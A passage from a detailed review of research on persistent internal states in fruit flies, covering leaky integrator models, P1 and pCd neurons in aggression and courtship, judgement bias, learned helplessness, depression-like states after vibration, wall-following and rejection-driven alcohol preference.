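A state can have one property without the other. If darker or faster shadows had a larger *g*, a state with a very short τ would still be larger after them, so it would be scalable but hardly persistent. A switch that stayed on after a shadow triggered it would be persistent but not scalable.

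The equation makes predictions that experiments could contradict. One is that extra shadows have less and less effect. In the example, *x* can never exceed 10.5, so no number of shadows one second apart could keep it above 1 for more than 24 seconds after the last one. Another is that two behaviours controlled by the same state through fixed thresholds should end a fixed time apart, however many shadows the fly sees. For example, if a fly avoids food while *x* is above 1 and walks unusually fast while *x* is above 0.1, these effects would end at about 6 and 29 seconds after two shadows, and at about 19 and 42 seconds after ten, a gap of 23 seconds in both cases. If the gap between two real behaviours changed with the number of shadows, one leaky integrator with fixed thresholds could not be controlling both.

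A close fit to a leaky integrator model would not show where in the fly the state is. When a fly steers in flight in response to a moving scene, calcium builds up in the endings of certain visual neurons as a leaky integrator's output would. A similar buildup in the visual system could add together the effects of successive shadows before the signal reached any central state, but it would not change how the fly responds to stimuli to its other senses.

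The same equation does not describe every lasting change in flies. In a leaky integrator, *x* peaks when the input stops, but after an amputation, a fly's heightened sensitivity to heat takes about five days to appear. Closely spaced stimuli also have the strongest effect in the equation, but in Boivin and colleagues' experiments on larvae, closely spaced light pulses reduced rolling and widely spaced ones increased it.

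### Air puffs and dopamine

After a series of strong air puffs, flies are hyperactive for about ten minutes and remain hypersensitive to startling stimuli, according to *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*. The puffs were closely spaced, as in the shadow experiments.

Researchers searched for mutations that strengthened the reaction to puffs and found one that affects DopR, the fly's counterpart of the mammalian D1 dopamine receptor. Cocaine, which increases the dopamine available between neurons, weakened the reaction in normal flies but had no effect in flies with the mutation, so it must act through DopR. Dopamine therefore seems to restrain this kind of agitation.

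Dopamine, acting through the receptor DopR, has opposite effects on agitation and on the wakefulness that alternates with sleep. Anderson and Adolphs cite this as evidence that flies have at least two forms of arousal. Researchers restored DopR to limited sets of neurons in mutant flies and found that the two effects arise in different circuits. Agitation is therefore more than increased wakefulness, and measuring general activity cannot show which form of arousal an experiment has changed.

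Other findings about dopamine are less consistent. Flies with reduced dopamine are more active than normal only when something disturbs them. Blocking the dopamine neurons makes flies hyperactive after a mechanical startle, and briefly activating these neurons calms flies that are already hyperactive. These results are all consistent with dopamine having a restraining role. However, *Compartment specific regulation of sleep by mushroom body* (2021) summarises work in which mutations of dopamine receptors or of the dopamine transporter made awake flies harder to arouse with puffs, light or touch. The tests may have measured different things, or different receptors may have been responsible. The effect of dopamine may also follow an inverted U, with both too little and too much weakening a response.

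The DopR results do not show whether dopamine itself maintains the state. A mutation that strengthens the reaction could make each puff add more agitation (a larger *g*) or make the agitation fade more slowly (a larger τ). Only a larger τ would mean that the receptor affects persistence. Measuring the peak and the rate of decay separately would distinguish the two.

### P1 neurons and a state that does not show

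The best evidence about how neurons sustain a state comes from studies of courtship and fighting. Hoopfer, Jung and colleagues searched for neurons that make males fight in *P1 interneurons promote a persistent internal state that enhances inter-male aggression* (2015). They crossed 3,038 strains, each with Gal4 in a different set of neurons, with flies carrying the heat-activated channel TrpA1, so that warming the offspring made those neurons fire. The males they tested had lived in groups, which makes males less aggressive.

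Activating the neurons interfered with social behaviour altogether in 815 strains. Among the rest, 19 fought significantly more than controls. Males from three of these strains also extended one wing towards other males, as they do when singing to a female. All three strains had Gal4 in the P1 neurons, which only males have and which were known to promote courtship. Activating just 8 to 10 P1 neurons on each side of the brain was enough to increase both behaviours.

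Fighting can sustain itself, because one male's attack may provoke another. To test for this, Hoopfer and colleagues paired each activated male with an ordinary one that did not fight back. The activated males lunged at these partners about as often as they lunged at each other. Males without wings, which cannot sing, also fought, so singing had not provoked the attacks. Activation therefore changed the fly itself, not just the exchange between the two males.

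They also kept the males apart until ten minutes after the stimulation. By then the singing had died away, but the males were still more aggressive than controls. This is stronger evidence of a central state than flies continuing to run after a shadow has passed. The males had no opponent during the delay, so the stimulation had changed how they would respond to another male, and their aggression cannot have been the continuation of a movement already under way.

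In the experiments with light, the kind of behaviour also changed as activation grew. Weak activation of P1 made males fight but not sing. Stronger activation made them sing during the light and suppressed fighting, which resumed when the light went off. If the state fades gradually after strong activation, it will pass back through the range in which males fight. Anderson and Adolphs had found few cases in flies where a state produces a different kind of behaviour as it grows, and this is a good candidate. However, the experiments set the intensity by changing the frequency of an artificial light, and a female may not activate these neurons over the same range.

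### The pCd neurons that P1 needs

After a brief stimulation, activity in the P1 neurons fades within tens of seconds, but the male goes on singing for minutes, so P1 does not hold the state itself. Jung, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons that function within an integrator to promote a persistent behavioral state*, therefore looked for longer-lasting activity in the neurons that respond to P1. They switched on P1 with light and followed a calcium marker in about 190 other neurons per fly, of which about 37 responded. In most of these, the signal lasted little longer than in P1, where its time constant was about 15 seconds, but in a cluster called pCd the median time constant was about 83 seconds. The pCd signal also rose in steps when P1 fired repeatedly, as expected of an integrator.

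Jung and colleagues then silenced the pCd neurons with a potassium channel that keeps cells from firing. Males still extended a wing while the light activated P1, but they largely stopped once it went off. Silencing pCd also greatly reduced the fighting that normally followed the light. The pCd neurons are therefore necessary for the lasting effects of P1, but not for the wing extension that occurs while P1 is being activated.

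Activating pCd neurons had no visible effect on a solitary male. When a dead female was present, activation greatly increased courtship, and the increase lasted for several minutes after the activating light went off. These neurons thus seem to amplify and prolong a response that something else has to start.

Jung and colleagues also watched social behaviour without stimulating any neurons. Over 15 minutes with a dead female, control males kept extending a wing at a roughly steady rate, whereas males with silenced pCd neurons did so less and less. Pairs of control males on food fought more over time, while pairs with silenced pCd neurons began at a similar level but did not escalate.

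A leaky integrator can explain both patterns. In Jung and colleagues' version, the other fly supplies input at a rate *R*, and the state leaks at a rate *T* per minute (1/τ). Under constant input, the state moves towards a level of *R*/*T*. In control males, courtship starts close to that level and stays steady, while fighting starts below it and rises. Raising *T* lowers the level, so courtship starts above it and declines, while fighting starts close to it and stays flat. Jung and colleagues fitted both sets of data by letting only *T* differ between the silenced flies and the controls. The fit is simple, but other models could also produce these curves, and Jung and colleagues did not measure *T* independently.

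### Is the state in the activity of the neurons?

The long-lasting activity in pCd could come from pCd's own circuit or from other neurons. Jung and colleagues activated P1 for 5 seconds, waited 25 seconds, and then silenced pCd for about 10 seconds with a light-sensitive channel. The calcium signal fell by about 68% and did not return to the level of controls afterwards. If other neurons had been supplying the activity, the signal should have recovered as soon as the silencing ended. The signal did recover in a neighbouring cluster, PPF2, which also stays active after P1 fires. Activating P1 again brought back the long response in pCd, so the silencing had not damaged the neurons.

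The same kind of interruption also affected aggression. Males that had spent five minutes with a female lunged more at other males afterwards. Briefly silencing pCd during the fight removed this effect, but briefly silencing P1 did not. This experiment matters because a female caused the state, whereas most of the other experiments began with artificial activation.

The pCd neurons cannot sustain the state alone. When Jung and colleagues activated them directly, the calcium signal had a time constant of only 13.4 seconds and did not add up over repeated stimulation. P1 probably activates a larger network, of which pCd is a necessary part. P1 and pCd do not appear to be in direct contact, so at least one other type of neuron probably links them. According to Caltech's report on the published study (*Neuron*, December 2019), it is still unclear how the pCd neurons stay active.

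The durations do not match completely either. If pCd activity faded with a time constant of 83 seconds, less than a thousandth of it would remain after ten minutes, yet Hoopfer and colleagues still found more aggression then. Their stimulation was different, and stronger or longer activation may keep pCd active for longer. If it does not, something else must sustain the state in the later minutes.

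### Lasting aggression in females

Female flies have no P1 neurons, but they also stay aggressive after brief stimulation of certain neurons. *The neural basis for a persistent internal state in Drosophila females* (2020) used a strain with Gal4 in two types of neuron, pC1d and pC1e. Activating them for two or five minutes made females aggressive for some time afterwards and prolonged activity in other neurons. The experiment activated both types together, so it could not show what each contributes.

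In an existing connectome of the female brain, a map of the connections between its neurons, pC1d and another type called aIPg make many connections with each other. aIPg neurons also connect among themselves. These loops suggested that the neurons might keep exciting one another after the stimulus ends.

Chiu, Robie and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila*. They separated two females with a sliding door, activated chosen neurons with light for 30 seconds, and opened the door ten minutes later. Females with activated aIPg neurons were more aggressive than controls. Activating pC1d alone had no such effect, but activating pC1d and pC1e together did, even though pC1e alone does not cause aggression. In preliminary tests, the state lasted at least ten minutes but was gone after thirty.

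The door removed a confound that would affect any group test. When the females could interact freely, even a modest increase in fly density made the aggression last longer. In the equation, another fly is a continuing input *s*(*t*), so aggression can last because the input continues rather than because the leak is slow. A running fly might likewise disturb its neighbours after a shadow, and testing flies singly would rule this out.

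The loop did not maintain the aggressive state. When Chiu and colleagues silenced pC1d, activating aIPg still produced lasting aggression. In recordings, neither aIPg nor pC1d remained active for long, even after five minutes of stimulation, and their calcium signals faded with time constants of about 5 to 20 seconds. They conclude that neurons further along the pathway probably maintain the aggression.

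Their evidence is good for these two types of neuron but has limits. They silenced pC1d permanently, so other neurons may have compensated, and a calcium signal could miss small changes in firing. They did not record from pC1e. The result also shows that a connectome, or map of connections between neurons, can identify possible loops, but experiments have to establish whether a loop keeps a state going.

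*Ecological cues orchestrate concerted courtship in a Drosophila host specialist* (October 2025) shows that the setting can determine whether a state lasts. Activating P1 neurons is enough to produce lasting courtship in *Drosophila melanogaster*, but the related species *Drosophila erecta* also needs a second cue. *D. erecta* males courted an immobilized female only briefly and lost interest when the light went off, but they kept courting when the odour of vinegar, which signals food, was present.

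### Recurrent activity, neuromodulators and biochemical timers

Chiu and colleagues divide the mechanisms that could maintain a state into electronic, biochemical and systemic ones. Electronic mechanisms rely on continued firing, which neurons in a recurrent circuit can sustain by exciting one another. A biochemical mechanism is a timer inside a neuron, such as a signalling molecule that decays slowly and makes the cell easier to excite while it lasts. Systemic mechanisms depend on hormones or neuromodulators that stay at high levels and affect many cells.

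| Mechanism | What outlasts the stimulus | Evidence in adult flies |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent activity | Firing in a circuit | Brief silencing of pCd ends its activity and the effect of a female on aggression |
| Neuromodulators | The level of a substance such as dopamine or a neuropeptide | Changes in DopR alter agitation after puffs, though dopamine may not hold the state |
| Biochemical timers | A molecular change inside a neuron | No direct evidence in these experiments, but a possible explanation in females |

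It is difficult for recurrent activity alone to last for minutes, because the feedback must be tuned very precisely. Feedback that replaces a fraction *f* of what leaks away, as in the octopamine loop of larvae, multiplies the time constant by 1/(1 − *f*). If activity in each neuron fades with a time constant of 20 milliseconds without feedback, *f* must be about 0.9998 for the circuit to reach 83 seconds. If *f* were 1% lower, the time constant would be only about 2 seconds, and real neurons vary by far more than 1%.

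A slower component makes the loop much more robust. If activity in the pCd neurons faded with the 13.4-second time constant that Jung and colleagues measured after direct stimulation, an *f* of 0.84 would be enough to extend it to 83 seconds, and lowering *f* by 1% would shorten it only to about 79 seconds. This calculation is rough because the calcium marker responds slowly, so the true time constant may be shorter. But it suggests that a slow chemical change inside neurons may make it easier for a loop to keep them active.

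Briefly silencing the neurons can help show what maintains a state. A state that depends on continuous firing should disappear for good, as the one in pCd did, whereas a state maintained by a neuropeptide or a slow molecular change should return when the neurons can fire again. In females, aIPg neurons make the neuropeptide sNPF, and neuropeptides can act over the minutes that the aggression lasts. Chiu and colleagues mention neuropeptides as a possibility, but none of these studies removed sNPF to test whether the aggression would still last.

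### Could the response to shadows be a sensitized startle?

A startle is a fast, stereotyped reaction to a sudden stimulus. *Evidence for Prepulse Inhibition of Visually Evoked Motor Response in Drosophila melanogaster* (2023) describes the fly's startle as an escape reflex that runs through the giant fibre system. Visual, mechanical and olfactory stimuli can all trigger it. Repeated shadows might simply make this reflex more sensitive, much as an injury sensitizes a larva to heat. The fly would then hop more at each shadow without being in a general defensive state.

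The giant fibres probably do not account for everything flies do when threatened. Fotowat (2009) distinguishes the escape these fibres drive in white-eyed flies when a light goes off from the escape that an approaching object provokes. Before jumping away from such an object, flies adjust their legs and raise their wings to take off in a suitable direction. A passing shadow differs from both stimuli, and it is uncertain which pathway produces the hops that Gibson and colleagues counted.

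A sensitized startle could explain why hops become more frequent with each shadow, but it does not easily explain why flies still walk fast and keep away from food after the last one, because a reflex needs a stimulus. The startle could still account for this if each one sets off a bout of running that lasts several seconds, and the bout is longer when the reflex is more sensitive. Flies would then return to food when the running ends.

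Several experiments could separate these explanations:

- **Test the fly after it has calmed down.** Hoopfer and colleagues and Chiu and colleagues found aggression after an interval without fighting. The equivalent would be to wait until a fly's speed is back to normal and then see whether it still hesitates to feed or court. A lingering bout of running could not explain such hesitation.
- **Use a different sense.** If shadows also strengthen the response to an air puff, the change is not confined to vision. This would not prove that there is a central state, however. In fish, as *Threat gates visual aversion via theta activity in Tachykinergic neurons* (2023) explains, a sound that startles the animal also strengthens its startle at an approaching object, possibly because signals from both senses excite the same neurons. The giant fibres also receive input from several senses.
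- **Block the escape and look for the rest.** If silencing the neurons that make a fly hop also removed the avoidance of food, the reflex would be the likely cause. If the avoidance remained, it would have to come from elsewhere.
- **Interrupt the state.** Once researchers have candidate neurons, they could silence them for a few seconds after the last shadow, as Jung and colleagues did with pCd, and see whether the fly calms down at once and stays calm.

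The 2023 study of threats also partly addresses the second test. After a mechanical threat, flies temporarily avoided a visual object. Unthreatened flies ignored the same object, so a stronger startle does not readily explain the avoidance, which depended on a single cluster of neurons that make tachykinin. These neurons may have no part in the response to shadows, because the threat in this study was mechanical, but they are an obvious place to start looking.

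## Valence and generalization: does the state carry over?

Shadows leave a fly agitated and keep it away from food, but this does not show that the state is bad for the fly, or that it would change how the fly behaves in another place or towards another stimulus. Valence and generalization are hard to test because shaking, shocks and hunger also change flies in simpler ways. A shaken fly may have a weaker sense of smell, remember less or move less, and any of these can look like a bad mood. The most informative experiments therefore test flies away from where the bad event happened and measure more than one behaviour.

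### Judgement bias

Anxious or depressed people are more likely to interpret ambiguous information as bad news, and animal welfare researchers have based a test on this. An animal first learns that one stimulus predicts something good and another something bad. Some of the animals then go through an unpleasant event, and all of them are given a stimulus between the two. If the stressed animals respond as though the bad outcome were coming more often than the others do, they have a negative judgement bias, or "pessimism". Bateson and colleagues reported this bias in shaken honeybees in 2011, and Deakin, Mendl and colleagues adapted the test to flies in *State-dependent judgement bias in Drosophila* (2018).

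The experiment used a T-maze, in which a group of flies can walk into either of two tubes. The flies smelled one odour for a minute while receiving electric shocks, and a second odour for a minute with sugar present. They then went back into their vials, and a laboratory mixer shook 15 of the vials for a minute while the other 15 stood undisturbed. A minute later, the flies from each vial had two minutes to choose between plain air and an odour, which was the sugar odour, the shock odour or an equal mixture of the two. Each vial took only one of these tests, so each test compared five shaken vials with five undisturbed ones.

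Among flies that made a choice, the share that entered the tube with the mixture was 19 percentage points lower after shaking (p = 0.025). Deakin and colleagues interpret this as a judgement bias like the honeybees', but say they cannot tell whether conscious experience accompanies it. Experiments from the 1970s independently support treating shaking as a negative event, because flies learned to avoid colours that had accompanied it.

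Altered movement is the easiest alternative explanation to rule out. Earlier insect tests recorded whether an animal responded, so a tired animal that failed to respond would look pessimistic. The T-maze counted only flies that walked into one of the two tubes. Shaken flies were 8 percentage points less likely than unshaken flies to make a choice in the test with the shock odour, but there was no such difference in the test with the mixture.

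Altered smell or memory is harder to exclude. A fly that smells poorly, or has half forgotten its training, should go to the sugar odour less often and to the shock odour more often. Shaken flies went to the sugar odour 16 points less often than undisturbed flies, which was just short of significance (p = 0.06). The difference for the shock odour was 10 points and not significant. Its direction can be inferred from Deakin and colleagues' finding that the effect of shaking depended on the odour (F = 3.93, p = 0.03). Their figures give this F value if shaken flies entered the shock odour more often than undisturbed flies, whereas F would be only about 0.3 if all three differences ran the same way. On this calculation, undisturbed flies entered the sugar odour about 46 points more often than the shock odour, but shaken flies only about 20 points more often.

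Pessimism does not predict this, since a pessimistic fly should avoid the shock odour at least as strongly as a calm one. Shaken honeybees, by contrast, responded more negatively to the odour that predicted something bad. The pattern in flies looks more like a general weakening of what they had learned, or of their response to odours.

Deakin and colleagues argue that the flies' memory was intact. Shaken flies went to the sugar odour significantly more often than untrained flies, and the shaking was gentler than shaking that causes mild brain injury in flies (about 1.2 metres per second, compared with 2.1). These controls show that some memory survived, but not that it was as strong as in undisturbed flies. The main text reports no test of whether shaken flies still smell normally, which could be checked by shaking untrained flies and then offering them the odours.

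The mixture was also not very ambiguous. Flies entered it about as often as the sugar odour and 35 points more often than the shock odour, probably because it smelled more like the sugar odour to them. The drop after shaking may therefore be the same drop that appeared with the sugar odour. One chemical always accompanied the shock and the other the sugar, so shaking could also have changed the flies' response to these specific chemicals. Swapping the odours for half of the flies would solve this problem, and Deakin and colleagues recommend testing a range of mixtures.

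Testing a range of mixtures would also help address a more general objection that *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* raises. After an animal is trained on two stimuli, its response varies gradually across the stimuli in between. If stress shifts or narrows this response curve, the animal can respond less to an intermediate stimulus without expecting anything worse. Testing a single mixture measures only one point on the curve, so it cannot show how the rest has changed.

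The bumblebee experiment in *Physically stressed bees expect less reward* had a stronger design. The bees learned that one colour led to a chamber with a large reward and another to a chamber with a small one. They then saw three intermediate colours. Bees that experimenters had shaken or briefly confined chose the large-reward chamber less often, and models of their choices suggested that they considered the large reward less likely. Baciadonna and colleagues know of only one judgement-bias study in flies, the one with 30 vials. In other animals, *Towards a comparative science of emotion* notes many positive findings and some null or opposite ones.

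### Learned helplessness

In the 1960s, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs electric shocks that only some of them could stop. The dogs without control later failed to escape from shocks they could easily have avoided. Yang, Bertolucci and colleagues (2013), in *Flies cope with uncontrollable stress by learned helplessness*, looked for the same effect in flies. One fly, the master, received heat as soon as it stopped walking and could end the heat by walking again. A second, the yoked fly, received the same heat at the same moments whatever it did. The masters reliably resumed walking, while the yoked flies stopped responding, walked slowly and rested for longer. The effect was stronger in females. Yang and colleagues concluded that the state has a cognitive part, in which the fly learns that its behaviour has no effect, and a second part that may be like a mood.

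Batsching, Wolf and Heisenberg (2016), in *Inescapable Stress Changes Walking Behavior in Flies*, repeated the experiment with electric shocks. Each fly had its own dark chamber, 29 mm long and 4 mm wide. A master fly received a shock when it had rested for more than a second, and its yoked partner received the same shocks. After 20 minutes, the shocks stopped and the flies stayed in the chamber for another 10 minutes. Across 220 pairs, yoked flies walked less and more slowly than masters and took fewer but longer pauses. Masters did not differ from 174 control flies that had received no shocks. Heat and shock reach the brain through different sensory neurons, so the similar results suggest that the lack of control matters more than the type of harm.

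The yoked flies seem to have learned that escaping was useless. When a shock came while both flies were resting, the yoked fly took longer to start walking. When Batsching and colleagues gave yoked flies control for another 20 minutes, they gradually became as active as flies that had been masters throughout.

A simpler explanation is that the shocks punished walking. Masters received shocks only when they were standing still, whereas yoked flies also received them while walking and could have learned to walk less. Batsching and colleagues consider this very unlikely but cannot exclude it. *Anti-instinctive Learning Behavior Revealed by Locomotion-Triggered Mild Heat Stress in Drosophila* describes a protocol that deliberately punishes walking, heating flies only while they move so that they learn to stay still. Comparing yoked flies shocked mostly at rest with those shocked mostly while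 walking would help test this explanation.

The state affected how flies did on two other tasks in the shock chamber. In one, flies received shocks on only one side of the chamber, and yoked flies did not avoid that side until the second round of training. In the other, yoked males took twice as long as masters to walk out into a brightly lit vial. Slow, inactive flies would do badly at both tasks, so neither result is strong evidence that the state affected more than walking.

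The difference between masters and yoked flies disappeared when the flies went somewhere new. It persisted when the experimenters sucked the flies into a tube and blew them back into a shock chamber, but not when the flies were moved to a heat chamber of similar size. Yoked males courted a female as much as masters did. In an open arena 86 mm wide, yoked flies and masters behaved alike, but both walked less and spent less time near the edge than flies that had received no shocks. The effect of the shocks therefore carried over to the arena, but the effect of lacking control did not. When the experimenters used heat instead of shocks, just taking the flies out and putting them back removed the difference.

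The tests that moved flies after electric shocks used only 20 to 34 pairs each, so they could have missed a small effect, and longer stress might produce a more general state. The introduction to Yang's 2015 thesis, *A systematic study of learned helplessness in Drosophila melanogaster*, describes a 1996 experiment in which flies that could not escape shaking in one maze were slower to escape in a different apparatus 12 hours later. Flies that could escape the shaking did not show this delay. This would be good evidence of carry-over if both groups received the same amount of shaking.

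### A depression-like state after days of vibration

Ries, Hermanns and colleagues (2017), in *Serotonin modulates a depression-like state in Drosophila responsive to lithium treatment*, looked for a longer-lasting state. They confined male flies in narrow tubes and vibrated them at 300 Hz in 20-second bursts, for 15 minutes at a time with half-hour breaks, over three or four days. Control males spent the same time in tubes, also without food or water, but were not vibrated. The main test was a narrow walkway with a 4.5 mm gap, slightly too wide for a fly to cross. Flies that try anyway make a characteristic reaching movement with their legs. After three days, vibrated males tried to cross on about 30% of their approaches, down from about 50%.

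Vibrated males also walked less of their own accord and took longer to start courting. After a startle, they still ran towards a light as fast as controls did, and they turned normally to follow a moving scene. Ries and colleagues conclude that the stress reduced behaviour flies start by themselves but not their responses to strong stimuli, and that the flies were neither exhausted nor injured.

The test with sweet food supports this conclusion. Hungry flies climbed a wall with a stripe of sweet glycerol across it, and vibrated males stopped at the stripe less often than controls. Ries and colleagues compare this with anhedonia, the loss of pleasure seen in depression. A tired fly should stop more often, so fatigue cannot easily explain both this result and the reduced climbing. A weaker sense of taste or less hunger could explain why the flies passed the food, but not why they courted later.

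Several treatments restored climbing in stressed flies. Lithium, which doctors use to stabilize mood, returned it to its earlier level at a low dose (5 mM) without changing how much unstressed flies climbed. At ten times that dose, both groups climbed excessively. The antidepressant fluoxetine and a substance the body converts to serotonin also helped. So did a night on sugar solution, unless the solution contained a drug that blocks serotonin production. Arabinose, a sugar that tastes sweet to flies but gives them no energy, also worked, so the relief did not come from extra calories.

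The effects on climbing depend on the mushroom bodies, paired structures in the fly brain that store memories of odours. Vibration reduced serotonin staining in one part of them, the α-lobes, by about 21% relative to a reference region. Ries and colleagues used RNA interference to reduce two serotonin receptors, each in a different group of mushroom body neurons. When they reduced the 5-HT-1A receptor, vibrated flies still climbed less, but sugar no longer restored their climbing. Reducing the 5-HT-1B receptor prevented vibration from lowering climbing. The stress and the relief therefore act partly through different cells.

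The drugs and genetic changes do not show that one state controls all the affected behaviours. Ries and colleagues measured recovery only by climbing, so it is unknown whether lithium or sugar also makes vibrated males court sooner or stop for sweet food again. By the test Anderson and Adolphs took from circadian clock research, a treatment that acts on a shared state should restore all of these behaviours together. The people scoring climbing could also soon tell which flies had been vibrated, although those running the other tests did not know.

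The experiment did not show that lack of control over the stress caused the state, because no group received the same vibration with a way to stop it. Two mutants with poor memory, *rutabaga* and *dunce*, developed the state as readily as normal flies. If the state depended on learning that escape is useless, these mutants might have resisted it. The state may therefore be a direct effect of prolonged stress, and different from learned helplessness.

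### Anxiety-like wall-following

Rats and mice in an open arena tend to stay near the walls, and researchers often treat more time in the centre as a sign of less anxiety. Flies in small chambers also keep to the walls. Mohammad, Aryal and colleagues (2016), in *Ancient Anxiety Pathways Influence Drosophila Defense Behaviors*, found that the anti-anxiety drug diazepam reduced this wall-following at all three doses they tested. They compared the standardized effect size with a pooled analysis of rodent experiments. Stress and changes to serotonin signalling also affected wall-following much as they do in mice. They inferred that flies and mammals share ancient pathways that control anxiety-like behaviour.

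Flies may follow walls for reasons unrelated to anxiety. Soibam and colleagues argued in 2012 that flies mainly explore the boundary of an arena, so a fly near the wall may be investigating it or looking for a way out. *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, from 2026, tries to reduce this problem by using very small arenas, where flies don't show the burst of exploratory walking that they show on entering large ones. The experimenters put single males in circular arenas 1 cm wide and recorded each fly's distance from the centre and the total distance it walked over ten minutes. Walking stayed steady throughout, which suggests that the flies were not reacting to a new place. They may still have been interested in the wall, though, and a fly 2 to 3 mm long is never far from the wall in such an arena.

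Flies walked more and stayed closer to the wall after one or two days without food, or after two days of isolation. Males repeatedly rejected by mated females also stayed closer to the wall. Giving the flies food, company or mates for a day mostly moved the measures back towards their earlier levels. Sharp taps on the arena increased wall-following, but it returned to normal within 30 minutes. Untreated flies behaved the same on three consecutive days, so repeated testing does not explain these changes.

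The better evidence that wall-following reflects valence comes from a group of dopamine neurons called PAM. Flies can learn to approach an odour when these neurons are active at the same time, so the neurons signal reward. Silencing them made flies stay closer to the wall, and activating them brought flies nearer to the centre. Neither diazepam nor silencing PAM neurons changed how far the flies walked, so a general loss of activity does not explain their effects on position.

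Other results conflict, including some within the 2026 study:

- Mohammad and colleagues found that raising and lowering the serotonin transporter, a protein that removes serotonin from between neurons, had opposite effects on wall-following. In the results section of the 2026 study, both changes reduced it. The discussion section states that both increased it.
- The text of the 2026 study reports that sexually deprived males moved away from the wall after mating, but the description of the figure reports that they moved closer to it. Mating is one of the clearest positive events in the experiment, so the direction matters.
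- Ten brief shocks made males in the 1 cm arena stay closer to the wall. Batsching and colleagues' females spent less time near the edge of an 86 mm arena after 20 minutes of shocks. The sex of the flies, the amount of shock and the size of the arena all differed, and any of them could have reversed the effect. But a measure that can point in opposite directions after similar events is a poor general indicator of a negative state.

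The 2026 study plots flies on two axes, valence and arousal, and compares their positions with human states such as "fearful" and "relaxed". It measured both in one small arena, so the results show that many events can change the same two movements. This supports the "many causes" strand of generalization more strongly than the "many effects" strand. According to the study, the test arrangement may largely explain why different treatments gave similar results.

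### Rejection, alcohol and reward

Research on mating provides the best evidence for positive states. Shohat-Ophir and colleagues reported in 2012 that males rejected by females drank more alcohol. They linked this to neuropeptide F, a signalling molecule related to one that affects feeding and anxiety in mammals. Rejected, isolated males had less of it than virgin or mated males. Flies also learned to prefer an odour paired with activation of the neurons that make neuropeptide F, which showed that the activation was rewarding. According to *A Fly's Eye View of Natural and Drug Reward*, flies prefer alcohol more when their neuropeptide F is low and less when it is high. The proposed explanation is that rejection leaves a male short of reward, and he makes up for it by drinking.

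Alcohol may also smell different to males with different mating histories. In *Juvenile hormone regulates the maturation of sexually dimorphic naive ethanol olfactory preference*, the odour of 23% ethanol attracted virgin males and repelled mated ones, and the attraction fell sharply between the third and fourth day of adult life. Rejected males could therefore drink more than mated males because mating made the odour unpleasant to the mated ones, even if rejection had no effect. Virgin males of exactly the same age that have never met a female are a better comparison for rejected males.

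Activating reward neurons has the opposite effect to rejection. Neurons that make another signalling molecule, corazonin, trigger ejaculation, and Zer-Krispil and colleagues concluded in 2018 that males find their activation rewarding. *Drosophila Corazonin Neurons as a Hub for Regulating Growth, Stress Responses*, a review, reports that activating these neurons with light removed the increased preference for alcohol in sexually deprived males. One proposed mechanism is a rise in neuropeptide F. According to the same review, corazonin neurons also influence the enzymes that break down alcohol and how severe a fly's "hangover" is, so activating them might change how the body handles alcohol instead of how much reward the male needs. A fly's choice of a place or an odour is therefore stronger evidence of reward than how much alcohol it drinks.

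Rejection also changes behaviour unrelated to alcohol. Ryvkin, Omesi and colleagues (2024), in *Failure to mate enhances investment in behaviors that may promote mating reward*, found that males that had repeatedly failed to mate avoided other males, fought more over females, copulated for longer and coped less well with stress. The researchers traced part of this to neurons with the neuropeptide F receptor, and interpret rejection as a form of social stress. But males also mate for longer and transfer more of certain seminal proteins when rivals are present. Much of the response could therefore be a strategy for competing over females, with reduced stress tolerance as a drawback, rather than an effect of a general bad state.

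In Ries and colleagues' experiment, eight sessions with unreceptive females over four days did not change how often males tried to cross the gap. Altering neuropeptide F also did not change the effect of vibration. Rejection and vibration therefore seem to produce different states, although both are presumably bad for the fly. Fighting may produce another state, since males that had repeatedly won or lost fights later differed in how they crossed gaps and explored objects (Kim and colleagues, 2018, cited in the 2026 study).

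### Which results show carry-over

The experiments differ in how many behaviours they tested and in whether the effect survived a change of place.

| Treatment | Behaviour that changed | Behaviour that did not change | Effect in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute of shaking | Choice between air and a mixed odour | Not tested | Yes, but weaker memory could explain it |
| Uncontrollable shocks | Walking, learning and leaving the chamber | Courtship | No difference from controllable shocks |
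| Days of vibration | Climbing, walking, courtship and stopping for sweet food | Running after a startle, turning with a moving scene | Yes |
| Hunger, isolation or tapping | Wall-following and walking | Not tested | Yes, but in one type of arena |
| Rejection by females | Alcohol intake, fighting, copulation and wall-following | Climbing | Yes |

Vibration and rejection are the clearest cases of carry-over. After vibration, flies differed from controls in several tests that did not involve the vibrating tube, and one of the changes, walking past food, is hard to attribute to reduced movement. After rejection, males behaved differently towards other males and alcohol as well as towards females. Learned helplessness is strong evidence that a fly can learn that its actions have no effect, but Batsching and colleagues' own tests are evidence against a state that carries over to other situations.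 The judgement-bias result looks like a carry-over effect, since the shaking did not involve odours, but it needs to be replicated with controls for smell and memory.

The evidence for valence is separate and comes mostly from other treatments. The best evidence is that flies learn to prefer an odour paired with activity in the neuropeptide F neurons and to avoid colours paired with shaking. Making fewer attempts to climb or spending more time near a wall does not by itself show that a fly is in an unpleasant state.

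Rejection comes closest to having both properties, because it changes several behaviours and lowers a signal whose release flies find rewarding. An experimenter could test its valence directly by letting males smell an odour while females reject them, then seeing whether the males avoid that odour when no females are present. They would have to avoid it more than males that had smelled the same odour alone.

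## Whether the injured state reaches beyond the escape response

Researchers have tested whether shaking, shocks, vibration and rejection change how flies behave in other settings, but they have hardly tested this for the loss of a leg. Almost all the evidence on amputated flies comes from jumps on a hot plate and recordings from a muscle involved in escape. In rodents, pain researchers usually also look for complex, lasting changes in ordinary behaviour, such as eating, moving or burrowing less, as Gibbons, Sarlak and Chittka (2022) explain in *Descending control of nociception in insects?* No published study appears to have measured sleep, feeding, learning, judgement bias or the response to a shadow in amputated flies, or to have tested whether they seek relief.

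| Property | Status after amputation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Shown | Flies still jump from a 38 °C surface after three weeks, though only one laboratory has tested them beyond one week |
| Scalability | Untested | Both laboratories used one severity of injury |
| Valence | Partly shown | Flies escape from a temperature they used to tolerate, but nobody has tested what they learn from it |
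| Generalization | Partly shown | Cutting one leg changes responses to heat and to electrical stimulation of the opposite leg, but only within escape |

The evidence for valence and generalization is weaker than "partly shown" suggests. A jump is only a withdrawal response, and a more excitable escape circuit would be enough to explain why a mechanical injury changes the response to heat.

### Severity of the injury

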